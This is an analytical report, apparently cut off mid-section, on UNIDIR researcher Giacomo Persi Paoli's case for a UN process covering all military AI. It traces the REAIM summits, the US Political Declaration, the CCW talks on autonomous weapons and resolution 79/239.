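# Giacomo Persi Paoli on REAIM, the US Political Declaration and the UN track on military AI

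## Persi Paoli's role and the separate tracks on military AI

Giacomo Persi Paoli, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), and his co-authors argue that diplomatic efforts begun outside the UN prepared the ground for international talks on military uses of artificial intelligence. They say a UN process should now cover the whole subject.

There are two main efforts outside the UN. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea began in 2023. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a set of non-binding guidelines that the United States introduced the same year and then asked other states to endorse.

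"The whole subject" is broad. In a commentary with the same title as the Declaration, Steene and Jenks (2023) insist that "military AI capabilities" is not a euphemism for autonomous weapons. (Only Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the Declaration; Jenks is a law professor and US Army legal adviser.) They include systems that advise commanders, combine intelligence data, run payroll or help pick officers for promotion. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, UNIDIR called defining the "military domain" a central challenge because states and regions interpret its scope differently.

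### The researcher and his institute

Persi Paoli spent 14 years as a warfare officer in the Italian Navy and later led research on defence science and technology at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, according to UNIDIR's profile *Giacomo Persi Paoli*. He became head of UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme and still held that title in an interview that UNIDIR (2026) published on 17 June 2026. By August, UNIDIR's profile *Francesca Bosco* listed Bosco, his deputy, as acting head.

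UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN. It does research, trains diplomats, convenes meetings and advises governments, but it does not vote or negotiate. Its influence depends on states taking up its ideas. The *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) gives an example from another field, in which the institute's research on small armed sea drones led to a proposal to widen the UN's register of conventional arms.

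It also relies almost entirely on voluntary funding. The regular UN budget supplied $786,422 of its $12.7 million revenue in 2025. Donors tied 93% of their contributions to particular projects or programmes.

REAIM's two founding hosts, the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea, both fund Persi Paoli's programme. The acknowledgements in UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (2025) also list Czechia, Germany, Italy, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft as funders. In 2025 the Netherlands gave $575,000 to the institute as a whole and the Republic of Korea gave $453,400, together about 9% of all voluntary contributions. Spain, which hosted the 2026 summit, gave $595,556. The United States gave $149,589 and received $299,830 in refunds, while Russia gave $100,000 and China $20,000.

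Besides these financial ties, UNIDIR prepared *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024) to support the work leading up to the Seoul summit, and in 2025 it held regional consultations in Europe, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East for the next summit. Persi Paoli is also an expert adviser to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched at the first summit, so he writes about REAIM partly as an insider. UNIDIR also has an institutional interest in the UN process he prefers, since its main work is advising states in UN forums.

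### Four tracks and their rules

In the June 2026 interview, Persi Paoli said that governments had often dealt with military AI in "more specialized – and fragmented – settings". Four of those settings, or tracks, matter most for his argument. They differ in who may speak, who can block a text and how much of military AI they cover.

The oldest track is an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The treaty's members held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), usually described as weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. The group decides by consensus, so one objection can stop a text. It drafted 11 guiding principles, which the treaty's members adopted in 2019. By October 2023, according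 to the American Society of International Law's article *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), the group had not agreed on a definition of LAWS or on whether to work towards a binding instrument. A clear majority of states wanted one, but the United States was among those opposed. In May 2023 the United States joined six other states in proposing draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. The group adopted neither those nor the rival proposals, and settled on four sets of non-binding conclusions.

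The group is nevertheless unusually open. In *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Yasmin Afina, who has written several UNIDIR studies on military AI, and her colleague Persi Paoli point out that civil society and research laboratories can normally speak unless states object. They also write that consensus makes every participating state's voice count, though they doubt that it helps discussions reach technical depth. Visas and travel costs keep some experts from poorer countries away from Geneva, and some delegations consist only of diplomats based there, who may be handling several other subjects.

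Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to its First Committee, and no single state can block them because a majority is enough. The resolutions carry political weight but do not bind states. The Assembly adopted resolutions on LAWS in 2023 and 2024, and at the end of 2024 it adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI as a whole. Companies, researchers and campaigners do not vote or negotiate there, but they can send written views when a resolution invites them. Afina and Persi Paoli welcome such invitations but find them less effective than they appear, because many technical experts never hear of them, nobody can tell how far the submissions shape the final report, and non-state contributors had to write in English under resolution 79/239.

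UNIDIR's summary of its 2025 road map slightly simplifies the history when it describes multilateral discussion before late 2024 as limited to LAWS. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council had already asked its advisory committee to study the human rights implications of new military technologies, including those that rely on machine learning. But the wider questions of military stability had no UN forum of their own.

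Each government decides whether to endorse REAIM's texts and the Political Declaration, and one that refuses cannot stop the others from doing so. Only states take part in the Declaration, whereas companies, academics and civil society groups help run REAIM's discussions.

| Track | Who takes part | How states agree a text | What support commits a state to | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
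| CCW expert group | States in the treaty; outside experts may speak unless states object | Consensus | Nothing legally binding so far | LAWS only |
| General Assembly | All UN members; others in writing, when invited | Majority vote | Political support; no legal duty | Any subject members raise: LAWS from 2023, all military AI from 2024 |
| REAIM | Invited governments, companies, researchers, civil society | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Political support; no legal duty | All military AI |
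| Political Declaration | Endorsing states | The US sponsors a text; each state chooses whether to endorse | A political promise to apply ten measures | All military AI, including autonomy |

### The Hague summit and the Call to Action

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' news item *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). States, companies, research bodies and civil society groups led breakout sessions, and government representatives also met separately.

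That intergovernmental segment produced the *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), which the Government of the Netherlands published. Most of its 25 points are shared views or invitations. Its supporters commit to "ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when militaries use AI. They accept that adopting AI too late may put a military at a disadvantage and that adopting it too early, without enough testing, may cause unintended harm. They invite states to write national strategies and help one another build expertise, and they ask companies to share good practice as far as security and commercial secrecy allow. The text sets no deadlines, requires no reporting and includes no way to check compliance.

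In two passages that bear directly on the later UN debate, supporters of the Call say they want developing countries in particular to share in the exchange, and they invite industry, academia and civil society to contribute "to the discussions at the multilateral level". From the start, then, they did not present the summit as exclusive or as a replacement for wider talks. A month later, in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, written for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Vestner and François-Blouin saw the summit's main contribution as widening a debate that had centred on LAWS. They were less sure that China, or the states seeking a complete ban on such weapons, would take an active part.

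The number of supporters depends on who was counting and when:

- On 16 February 2023 the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, spoke of more than 60 countries in his *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023).
- In March 2023 Vestner and François-Blouin gave 57 states, the figure that the American Society of International Law's article repeated in October.
- In a letter to parliament on the summit's results, the Government of the Netherlands wrote of more than 50 countries.
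- In September 2024 Joyce Lee of Reuters, in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, recalled around 60.

The Government of the Netherlands' official list, *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), is for territories as well as countries, which may account for a little of the spread.

China endorsed the Call. The Dutch ministers told parliament this and named the United States and China as the two most important players in the field. Russia, which the organisers had not invited, did not endorse it. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa also had not endorsed it in October 2023.

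Afina and Persi Paoli count two outcomes of the summit besides the Call. One is GC REAIM, and the other is a series of regional consultations that the Dutch and South Koreans held in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and online, before the next summit.

### The Political Declaration

The US State Department unveiled its Political Declaration at the same summit, on 16 February 2023. Its content was already largely American policy. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, NATO had followed with similar ones, and the Declaration extended them to a wider group of states. Steene and Jenks trace its clause on bias, for instance, to the Pentagon's principle that AI should be "equitable".

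The first version of the US Political Declaration had twelve practices. For months no other state signed it publicly, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In November 2023 the United States issued a revised text with ten measures. It had dropped the provisions on nuclear weapons, which CNAS wanted it to restore. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. Later that month Wang, in the South China Morning Post, reported 45 countries. CNAS put the number at more than 50 in March 2024, and Afina and Persi Paoli at "over 50" in May 2025. More than half of the countries in the CNAS count were European, but Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic had also joined.

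The ten measures concern how a defence ministry builds and runs its systems. States should use legal reviews or similar steps to keep military AI within international law, and senior officials should oversee applications with serious consequences. Anyone who uses a system or approves its use should have enough training to judge its limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without thinking. Each system should have an explicit, well-defined purpose and undergo rigorous testing throughout its life. States should also have safeguards against failure, such as a way to disengage or switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

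Endorsing states say that they *will* implement these measures, which is a firmer promise than anything in the Call to Action. The promise is still political, and Steene and Jenks stress that the Declaration does not add to or alter legal obligations. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a state was keeping its promise. The transparency measure requires only that a state's own defence personnel can audit a system's data and design, and each state decides what counts as the "appropriate information" about implementation that it undertakes to publish.

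The Declaration includes a commitment to keep meeting, and the United States planned a first meeting of endorsing states for early 2024. The endorsing states have since formed three working groups, on assurance, accountability and oversight. These correspond, respectively, to the Declaration's provisions on testing and assurance over a system's life, a responsible human chain of command, and supervision by senior officials.

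People disagreed from the beginning about whether this work supports the UN talks or competes with them. Endorsing states promise to promote the measures in other forums "without prejudice to ongoing discussions" there, which is, by diplomatic standards, a clear statement that the work is meant to complement those discussions. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons did not believe it. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of such campaigners, called the February version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine the treaty effort. The suspicion had some basis, since the United States was promoting voluntary practices in The Hague while opposing a binding instrument in Geneva. But the expert group had struggled to agree for years before the Declaration existed, and its consensus rule explains much of that.

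The Declaration's membership is a harder obstacle to building global rules on it. China had endorsed the Call to Action nine months earlier but did not join the Declaration. Wang cited analysts who thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options. Russia was not invited to The Hague, and India and Brazil had not endorsed the text agreed there. All four countries have a seat in the CCW expert group, but its mandate covers only LAWS. Of the four tracks, only the General Assembly is open to all four countries and can discuss military AI as a whole.

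## 2020 to 2024: from summit preparation to the first UN resolution

Three years before the first REAIM summit, Persi Paoli was already arguing that arms control had to reach beyond autonomous weapons, though he then looked to the CCW rather than the General Assembly. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) studied decision-support systems, software that analyses information and advises commanders. Their worries included unintended escalation. An algorithm can repeat the biases in its training data, an enemy can feed it deceptive inputs, and officers may trust its advice too much or reject it simply because a machine produced it.

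They thought states were unlikely to negotiate a single treaty on military AI soon, so they proposed a combination of smaller measures. States could agree to treat decision-support systems as a "means or method of warfare". That would bring the systems under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method would break international law. Export controls could cover AI chips or the equipment used to make them, because algorithms are hard to stop at a border. Governments and industry could also write standards for explainability and predictability. In a crisis, a state could then tell others which standard its system met.

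Persi Paoli and colleagues also wanted governments to issue national directives that defined terms, assigned responsibility at each stage of a system's life and set conditions for testing and use. Publishing these directives would be a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes states less likely to misread each other. They suggested that the CCW draft a model directive for governments to adapt. Their example was the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which had already influenced the terms of the CCW talks and the positions of some other states.

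Several measures in the 2020 paper, including legal reviews, testing and user training, reappeared in the Political Declaration. This is weak evidence of influence, because both documents drew on Pentagon policy.

### The Bellagio meeting and the policy brief

In March 2024 UNIDIR and Microsoft held the first meeting of their Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) at the Bellagio Center, with experts from industry, civil society and other fields. The participants reviewed how armed forces were using AI and identified six priorities for further work. Afina and Persi Paoli set these out in UNIDIR's policy brief for the Seoul summit. They did not name the participants or explain how the group had narrowed its list, so readers cannot tell whose priorities these were.

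Under each heading they made several recommendations:

- **Knowledge base:** UNIDIR should maintain a lexicon of how states use terms such as "autonomy" and "control", along with a taxonomy of risks. Afina and Persi Paoli thought universal definitions were unattainable and that arguing over them could hold up progress, as it had in the CCW expert group.
- **Trust:** States should publish their interpretations of the law, identify "red lines" based on evidence, and set up ways to monitor and verify compliance. They may need to repeat legal reviews, because an AI system can change after it has passed one.
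- **The human element:** Researchers should study where people affect a system's performance, and budgets should include the cost of training and supervision.
- **Data:** States and companies need verifiable standards for military data and regular assessments of its effects on human rights.
- **Life cycle:** Buyers need procurement guidelines, and owners need agreed ways to retire old systems. Otherwise, some may get rid of outdated AI by passing it to somebody else.
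- **Destabilization:** States should develop norms for themselves and for non-state actors, in a code of conduct or, if they want one, a treaty.

The brief was favourable to every existing track. It began with the military domain because preparations for Seoul and the Political Declaration had created momentum there, and it sought outside experts' support for both the First Committee and REAIM without ranking one above the other. Its warning about fragmentation concerned incompatible definitions and regulations rather than the number of forums. It proposed several new forums, including a platform on military data, another on destabilization and a global network of scientists, and suggested that RAISE, a project of the authors' own institute, could help to set up the network.

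### What states said at the regional consultations

While UNIDIR was preparing its brief, the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea consulted other governments at five meetings in the first half of 2024, with Singapore, Türkiye, Kenya, Chile and Costa Rica as co-hosts. The first meeting was in Singapore on 27 February. It was followed by one in Istanbul, an online session for Europe and North America, one in Nairobi, and a final meeting in Santiago on 14 June. Before each of the four in-person meetings, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue ran a one-day exercise in which participants worked through situations such as buying surveillance AI from abroad.

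*The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) is this report's only detailed source on the series. Afina attended all five meetings. Persi Paoli advised on the work and reviewed the text, but the findings are hers. She lists participants from governments, UNIDIR, the UN disarmament office, GC REAIM, defence universities and research institutes, and names no companies.

Governments in most regions agreed that military AI had benefits, that international law applied and that people had to remain accountable. They also wanted help with training and expertise, more regional dialogue and a role for non-state experts. Many Latin American and Caribbean governments worried more about organised crime than about war between states, so their meeting also covered policing and border security. Asian governments were particularly interested in AI at sea. African governments generally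 prioritised a regional instrument, perhaps even over an international one, because they thought it could be more specific.

Governments disagreed most sharply about what the discussions should lead to. Some wanted a treaty on military AI, some wanted to deal with LAWS first, and others thought existing law was enough. They also disagreed about the forum. Some valued talks outside the UN for their flexibility and inclusivity, while others insisted on keeping them inside so as not to jeopardise the UN's work. REAIM's organisers therefore heard the main objection to their project from participants they had invited, months before the Seoul summit. Afina seldom says which states held a view, or how many, so her account doesn't show how common the objection was.

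She concluded that different approaches need not cause fragmentation if states coordinate them. Governments told her they wanted clearer mandates for REAIM, the Political Declaration, the CCW expert group, the First Committee and several other processes, so that these would complement one another.

### The Seoul summit

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that more than 90 governments attended the ministerial roundtable and 61 supported the final text, the Blueprint for Action. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* put attendance at 96 countries.

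The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has 20 paragraphs and is more specific than the Call to Action. It singles out five uses: AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Its supporters accept that people can never transfer responsibility to machines. They also stress human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a subject the United States had dropped from its Declaration ten months earlier.

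The Blueprint's supporters list REAIM, the Declaration, the CCW expert group and several UN discussions, and want them to be "synergistic and complementary". This answers the governments that had worried about competition between the tracks only in principle, because they had asked who should do what and the Blueprint assigns no roles.

China, a supporter of the Call to Action, was among roughly 30 governments that attended without endorsing the Blueprint, Lee reported. The Chinese newspaper Global Times accused foreign media of hyping China's decision and quoted foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as saying that China wanted states to reach consensus through dialogue and build an "open, just and effective mechanism" for governing security. In the Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that democracies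 took a more values-driven approach to "responsible AI" than authoritarian governments did. Israel's absence from the list of endorsers fits that explanation poorly. Rosen also reported that Chinese representatives had privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, so China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint did not mean it was indifferent.

Persi Paoli called the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and warned that many countries might not engage if the process went "too fast, too soon". He also urged governments to keep talking between summits. The outcome in Seoul partly supports his warning, since the more specific text lost China's backing. But it also shows that a cautious pace does not guarantee participation. By Rosen's account, the Blueprint was already the lowest common denominator, yet about a third of the governments present did not support it.

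Waiting also has a downside. Alexi Drew, a technology adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, pointed out that companies were selling the systems in question just outside the meeting. Implementation was another weak point. *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, called the Blueprint a step beyond the Call to Action but argued that it would do little for governance unless countries committed resources to it.

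### Resolution 79/239

South Korean officials said in Seoul that they planned to raise military AI at the General Assembly in October on the basis of the Blueprint. South Korea and the Netherlands then tabled a draft resolution, dated 16 October 2024, which had 22 sponsors, according to the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). The sponsors included the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany; Kenya, Singapore, Chile and Türkiye, which had all co-hosted regional consultations; and Brazil, which had not endorsed the Call to Action by October 2023.

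The draft had more than 60 co-sponsors by the time the First Committee voted. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against. Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. China neither opposed the draft nor abstained. On 24 December the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, with its text unchanged from the October draft, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

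The resolution's nine operative paragraphs are modest. In them the UN General Assembly:

- affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI;
- encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks at every level, to keep assessing them, and to hold exchanges with outside experts, including within the UN;
- encouraged UN bodies to share knowledge, if donors paid for it;
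- called on states to help developing countries voluntarily;
- asked the Secretary-General to collect views from states and outside organisations and to report on them, with a catalogue of proposed norms;
- put the subject on its agenda for the following year.

The resolution requested views but did not open negotiations or create a working group. The request had a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", which protected the CCW expert group's role. The resolution still included weapons, since its preamble mentions AI in "weapons, weapon systems, and other means and methods of warfare". The sponsors thus created a forum for the whole subject but steered its first round of work away from what the expert group already handled.

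### What passed from one text to the next

The same two governments led the work on all three texts, so some resemblance is to be expected. The differences tell us more.

| Point | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Resolution 79/239, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life cycle | "All stages of development, deployment and use" | The "entire life cycle" | Eleven stages, from pre-design to decommissioning |
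| International law | General references to legal obligations | Names the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, "as applicable" | Names the same three and affirms that the law applies to "matters governed by it" |
| Capacity-building | Invites states to train people and share knowledge, with attention to developing countries | Commits supporters to cooperate and links training to full participation in governance talks | Calls for voluntary help to developing countries |
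| Outside experts | May join the Call itself | May "support and associate with" a text that states join | May send written views; states may include them in exchanges |

The description of the life cycle and the legal references became more detailed. The Government of the Netherlands' Call, for example, did not mention humanitarian law by name. The gain in legal precision is smaller than it looks, because affirming that the law applies to matters it governs does not settle what it requires of any particular system. The resolution commits no money to capacity-building, a weakness RSIS also found in the Blueprint.

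Meanwhile, outside experts lost some of their formal standing. Companies and universities could join the same text as governments in The Hague, while in the General Assembly's first round they could contribute only to an annex. This is partly how the UN works, but it matters for any plan to move the subject there, particularly for Persi Paoli, who had argued since 2020 that private companies had much of the necessary expertise.

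The resolution's sponsors also left out any provision on nuclear weapons, everything on the Blueprint's list of high-impact combat uses, and the Blueprint's statement that responsibility can never pass to machines. The resolution mentions human judgement and control over the use of force only in its preamble. It does not name REAIM or the Political Declaration, but acknowledges "national, regional, subregional and global efforts", a phrase that governments outside both could accept more easily.

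Some passages in the Blueprint and the resolution clearly have a common source. Both documents warn of an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, and both refer, with a difference in spelling, to measures that "relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". Together with South Korea's announcement in Seoul, these passages are good evidence that the summit's hosts carried their work into the UN. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications*, by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, also connects the resolution with the political momentum of the earlier initiatives.

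REAIM was not the only model. Afina and Persi Paoli point out that the Assembly's 2023 resolution on LAWS had used the same procedure, a call for views followed by a report from the Secretary-General. The idea of covering a system's whole life cycle also predates REAIM and appears in the CCW's 2019 guiding principles.

It is much harder to establish whether REAIM persuaded anyone who had not already supported it. About 100 more states voted for the draft than had endorsed the Blueprint, but the draft was less demanding and the forum was different. These two differences could also explain China's change of position. Sponsorship did not guarantee lasting support either, as the United States opposed the follow-up resolution a year later, Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

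## 2025: the case for one UN process covering all military AI

States and outside organisations had until 11 April 2025 to send the UN Secretary-General the views that resolution 79/239 had invited. Persi Paoli and Afina wrote a guide for governments preparing their views, and with four UNIDIR colleagues they submitted the institute's own. That submission, a ten-step "road map", contains Persi Paoli's fullest argument for a UN process on military AI.

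Persi Paoli and Afina's (2025) guide, *AI in the Military Domain*, gave governments background information, points to consider and suggested reading. They hoped this would help the Secretary-General's report reflect a geographically representative range of views. A small foreign ministry with no AI specialist would have found the guide useful. But UNIDIR was also using it to help frame a debate in which it was taking a position.

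The road map's subtitle calls it "evidence-based", and most of the evidence is UNIDIR's own. Its listed references are 18 earlier UNIDIR works and one outside publication, which two of the road map's authors wrote.

### The argument

Persi Paoli and his co-authors begin by crediting the efforts outside the UN. They write that REAIM and the Political Declaration are not universal, but that they drew attention to the issue, moved the debate beyond LAWS and "served as incubators for policy action". *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a web page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), likewise says that "several plurilateral groups outside the UN" held the earlier discussions.

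The word "incubators" suits REAIM better than the Declaration, because the summits' link to resolution 79/239 is much clearer.

No intergovernmental process deals with military AI as a whole, so governments discuss it in specialist bodies, each with a narrow field such as cyber security or autonomous weapons. UNIDIR accepts that specialist talks are necessary but worries that nothing broader connects them, which "risks creating governance loopholes that could be exploited by malicious actors". It therefore argues that a UN process should make the discussions coherent and give them a common foundation.

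Persi Paoli and his co-authors attribute the fragmentation to the lack of an overall process. They do not blame REAIM or the Declaration, although one could argue that these two efforts outside the UN, with their different members, made it worse.

The claim about loopholes is the weakest step in the argument. The paper gives no example of a loophole, and terrorist groups do not take part in UN talks, though agreed rules on selling and retiring AI systems might keep some systems out of their hands. The claim makes more sense if it is about states. A government can truthfully say that its targeting software is not an autonomous weapon and so falls outside the CCW expert group's mandate. It still has to obey humanitarian law, but other governments have no regular forum in which to ask how it does so.

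A process covering all military AI also needs a rough scope. UNIDIR suggests sorting military operations into four types: armed conflict, other operations that require force (such as counter-piracy), support for national security (such as border control), and assistance (such as disaster relief). It acknowledges that the types overlap and that an operation can move between them as violence increases. It doesn't want a single definition because it fears this would exclude states whose armed forces do police work.

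UNIDIR published the road map in July 2025 with the same argument and multilateral recommendations, but a different summary. In the new summary, UNIDIR calls resolution 79/239 "a significant milestone"; in the old one, it had said only that the resolution expanded the dialogue. UNIDIR also added a table of recommended actions and a statement that the proposed principles could grow into voluntary norms and support "future multilateral instruments". The summary is thus a little more ambitious about where a UN process might lead, although the body of the text had already included the step from principles to norms.

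### What a UN process would produce

The UN process is only one of the ten recommendations; two others concern regional organisations, and seven are for national governments and their armed forces.

Persi Paoli and his co-authors would start the UN process with a set of core principles. They suggest borrowing language that states have already adopted by consensus in UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, the Global Digital Compact (a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology) and the CCW's 11 guiding principles. This would leave more time to work out what the principles mean for armed forces. For instance, states might discuss how far they must be able to trace an AI system's decisions to investigate a suspected violation of humanitarian law.

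States could later develop the principles into voluntary norms, in a code of conduct or a political declaration, with separate technical documents on matters such as testing. UNIDIR also proposes confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information, notifying other governments of certain exercises or deployments that involve AI, setting up joint groups of technical experts, and reporting accidents or near misses. States could still negotiate binding rules on particular uses, such as AI in LAWS, which the authors expect specialist forums to handle.

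The norms build on the principles, but the authors say that states could carry out each measure separately. For example, two rivals could start notifying each other of exercises before anyone had agreed on principles. The authors also want training and other help for states with less expertise, and a formal place in the talks for companies, academics and civil society.

The road map cites a precedent from small arms control for combining general norms with technical documents, but does not explain it. In 2001 UN members adopted a Programme of Action against the illicit trade in small arms, a political agreement that covers subjects such as export controls, stockpile security and the destruction of surplus weapons. The International Tracing Instrument, which is also not legally binding, followed in 2005 and deals with one technical part of the problem. Under it, states undertake to have weapons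 marked, keep records and help one another trace illicit guns.

The precedent is a good model for the structure of an AI agreement but a poorer one for its content. A rifle's serial number identifies it anywhere, but an AI system's test results may hold only under the conditions of the test. UNIDIR gives the example of a system that meets the standard for use in a desert but may not perform equally well in snow. An AI counterpart to the tracing agreement would therefore have to standardise testing methods, which is harder than agreeing to mark guns with serial numbers.

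The recommendations do not mention REAIM or the Political Declaration. One likely reason is that they were meant to draw on language adopted by consensus in multilateral processes, which rules out both. But the voluntary norms they describe, with technical documents on AI assurance, are close to what the Declaration's endorsers were already discussing in their working group on assurance. The road map does not say whether the two efforts should continue separately, feed drafts into the UN or end. Its analysis hints at one possible role by naming REAIM as a forum that includes outside experts by design, but that is not enough for a government deciding whether to pay for another summit.

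### An illustration: software that ranks targets

An AI system could rank targets without firing any weapons. It could combine drone footage with intercepted messages and give an officer a list of buildings in order of military importance. The officer would decide whether to attack, and a separate crew would carry out the attack.

The system falls outside the usual description of LAWS because it does not engage targets. It would probably come within the CCW expert group's mandate if the army connected it to a weapon that automatically attacked the first building on the list. The Political Declaration covers the system in its current form if the army's government has endorsed the text. REAIM's Blueprint and resolution 79/239 also cover it, though in 2025 the resolution had led only to a collection of views. Three of the four tracks therefore include the system, but none of them gave all governments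 a continuing forum to discuss it.

The table applies UNIDIR's proposals to this system. The details are illustrative and do not come from the road map.

| Proposed measure | What it could add |
|---|---|
| Core principles | Agreement that commanders answer for each attack, and on the records an investigator would need |
| Voluntary norms | Common methods for testing the system where the army plans to use it, and again after major updates |
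| Confidence-building measures | Notice of exercises that use the system, and a way to report that it mistook a hospital for a barracks |
| Help for states with less expertise | Training for officers whose government has bought the system from abroad |
| A formal place for outside experts | Evidence from developers on the system's limits and from humanitarian groups on harm to civilians |
| Binding rules on particular uses | A ban on connecting the system to a weapon without human approval of each attack |

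An army could do much of this without waiting for the UN. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) discuss a very similar case in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, one of two policy notes they wrote for GC REAIM in May 2025. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, could allow an AI system to flag targets but require a person to confirm each one before a lethal attack. The army could record the orders in logbooks and review each mission afterwards for mistakes. A confirmation rule depends on officers being able to disagree with the machine, so the note recommends exercises in which they practise overriding it.

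The authors chose such tools partly because they thought geopolitics had made new treaties difficult. They examine eight kinds, from purchasing contracts that require explainable software to procedures for retiring old systems. They would also allow exceptions. If a swarm of drones attacked a warship, for example, a higher commander might authorise the defences to act without human confirmation.

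In the note, Persi Paoli and Afina write that the military chain of command already provides the structure needed to avoid an accountability gap. In the road map, they and their colleagues are less confident, warning that AI may blur that chain. The two positions are compatible if the question is only who approved an attack. In the example, the chain of command identifies the officer, but it may not show whether the fault lay in the officer's judgement, the training data or the developer's design.

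The note also contains a good argument for international talks, though only in a footnote. Armed forces' internal rules vary in quality, and governments align them only where this gives a military advantage, as it does within an alliance. Rivals have no such incentive, but confidence-building measures are mainly meant to prevent misunderstandings between rivals.

In the other note, Afina and Persi Paoli welcome regional meetings because these can reflect local security problems and help officials find counterparts in neighbouring countries. But they want organisers to be clear about what each meeting is for and to make sure that different efforts complement one another. Otherwise the result could be "harmful fragmentation across regions and across communities". The danger here is that regions develop incompatible approaches to the same subject, while the road map dealt with gaps between subjects.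 This could well happen, since African governments had already favoured a regional instrument in the 2024 consultations. UNIDIR proposes that regional organisations, such as the European Union and the African Union, compare their approaches directly.

### GC REAIM's route to the UN

GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design*, published in September 2025, proposes a role for the summits, which the road map leaves open. The commission wants a permanent dialogue among states, companies and civil society, with a yearly REAIM meeting as the "building block". The dialogue could later join an existing secretariat or move into the UN system "as appropriate". Working groups would cover subjects including autonomous weapons, intelligence, cyber operations and decision support.

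UNIDIR would begin with the UN's member states and bring outside experts into their talks, while GC REAIM would begin with a mixed forum and move it towards the UN. The commission's route has practical advantages, since the summits already exist, outside experts already attend, and Russia cannot vote against holding one. But governments that stayed away from REAIM, or refused to endorse its texts, might not accept a UN process that grew out of it. The proposed group on autonomous weapons would also overlap with the CCW expert group, whose work UNIDIR would leave where it is.

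The two proposals have much in common. GC REAIM also suggests non-binding norms, confidence-building measures and a network of experts to help states with less knowledge, and it leaves room for binding rules, up to a framework convention. It goes further on nuclear weapons, calling on states to agree "at a legally binding level" that people will keep control of any decision to use them. Somewhat oddly, it then says that national policy declarations would be one way of doing this, although such declarations do not normally bind other states or later governments.

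Persi Paoli advised the commission, but only the chair and commissioners are responsible for the report's views, so the report is not evidence that his position has changed. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), the commission's secretariat, reports in *Responsible by Design*, its account of a UN event, that he welcomed the report's conceptual clarity and its many suggestions for national action, as a supporter of either route could.

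### Weak texts, duplication and industry influence

A forum that includes every state may produce texts too weak to change anything. Afina and Persi Paoli themselves provide some of the evidence for this when they question the technical depth of the CCW group's consensus-based talks. The 2001 small-arms talks are also a discouraging precedent. The United States objected to provisions on private gun ownership and on sales to non-state groups, and the Programme of Action left both out.

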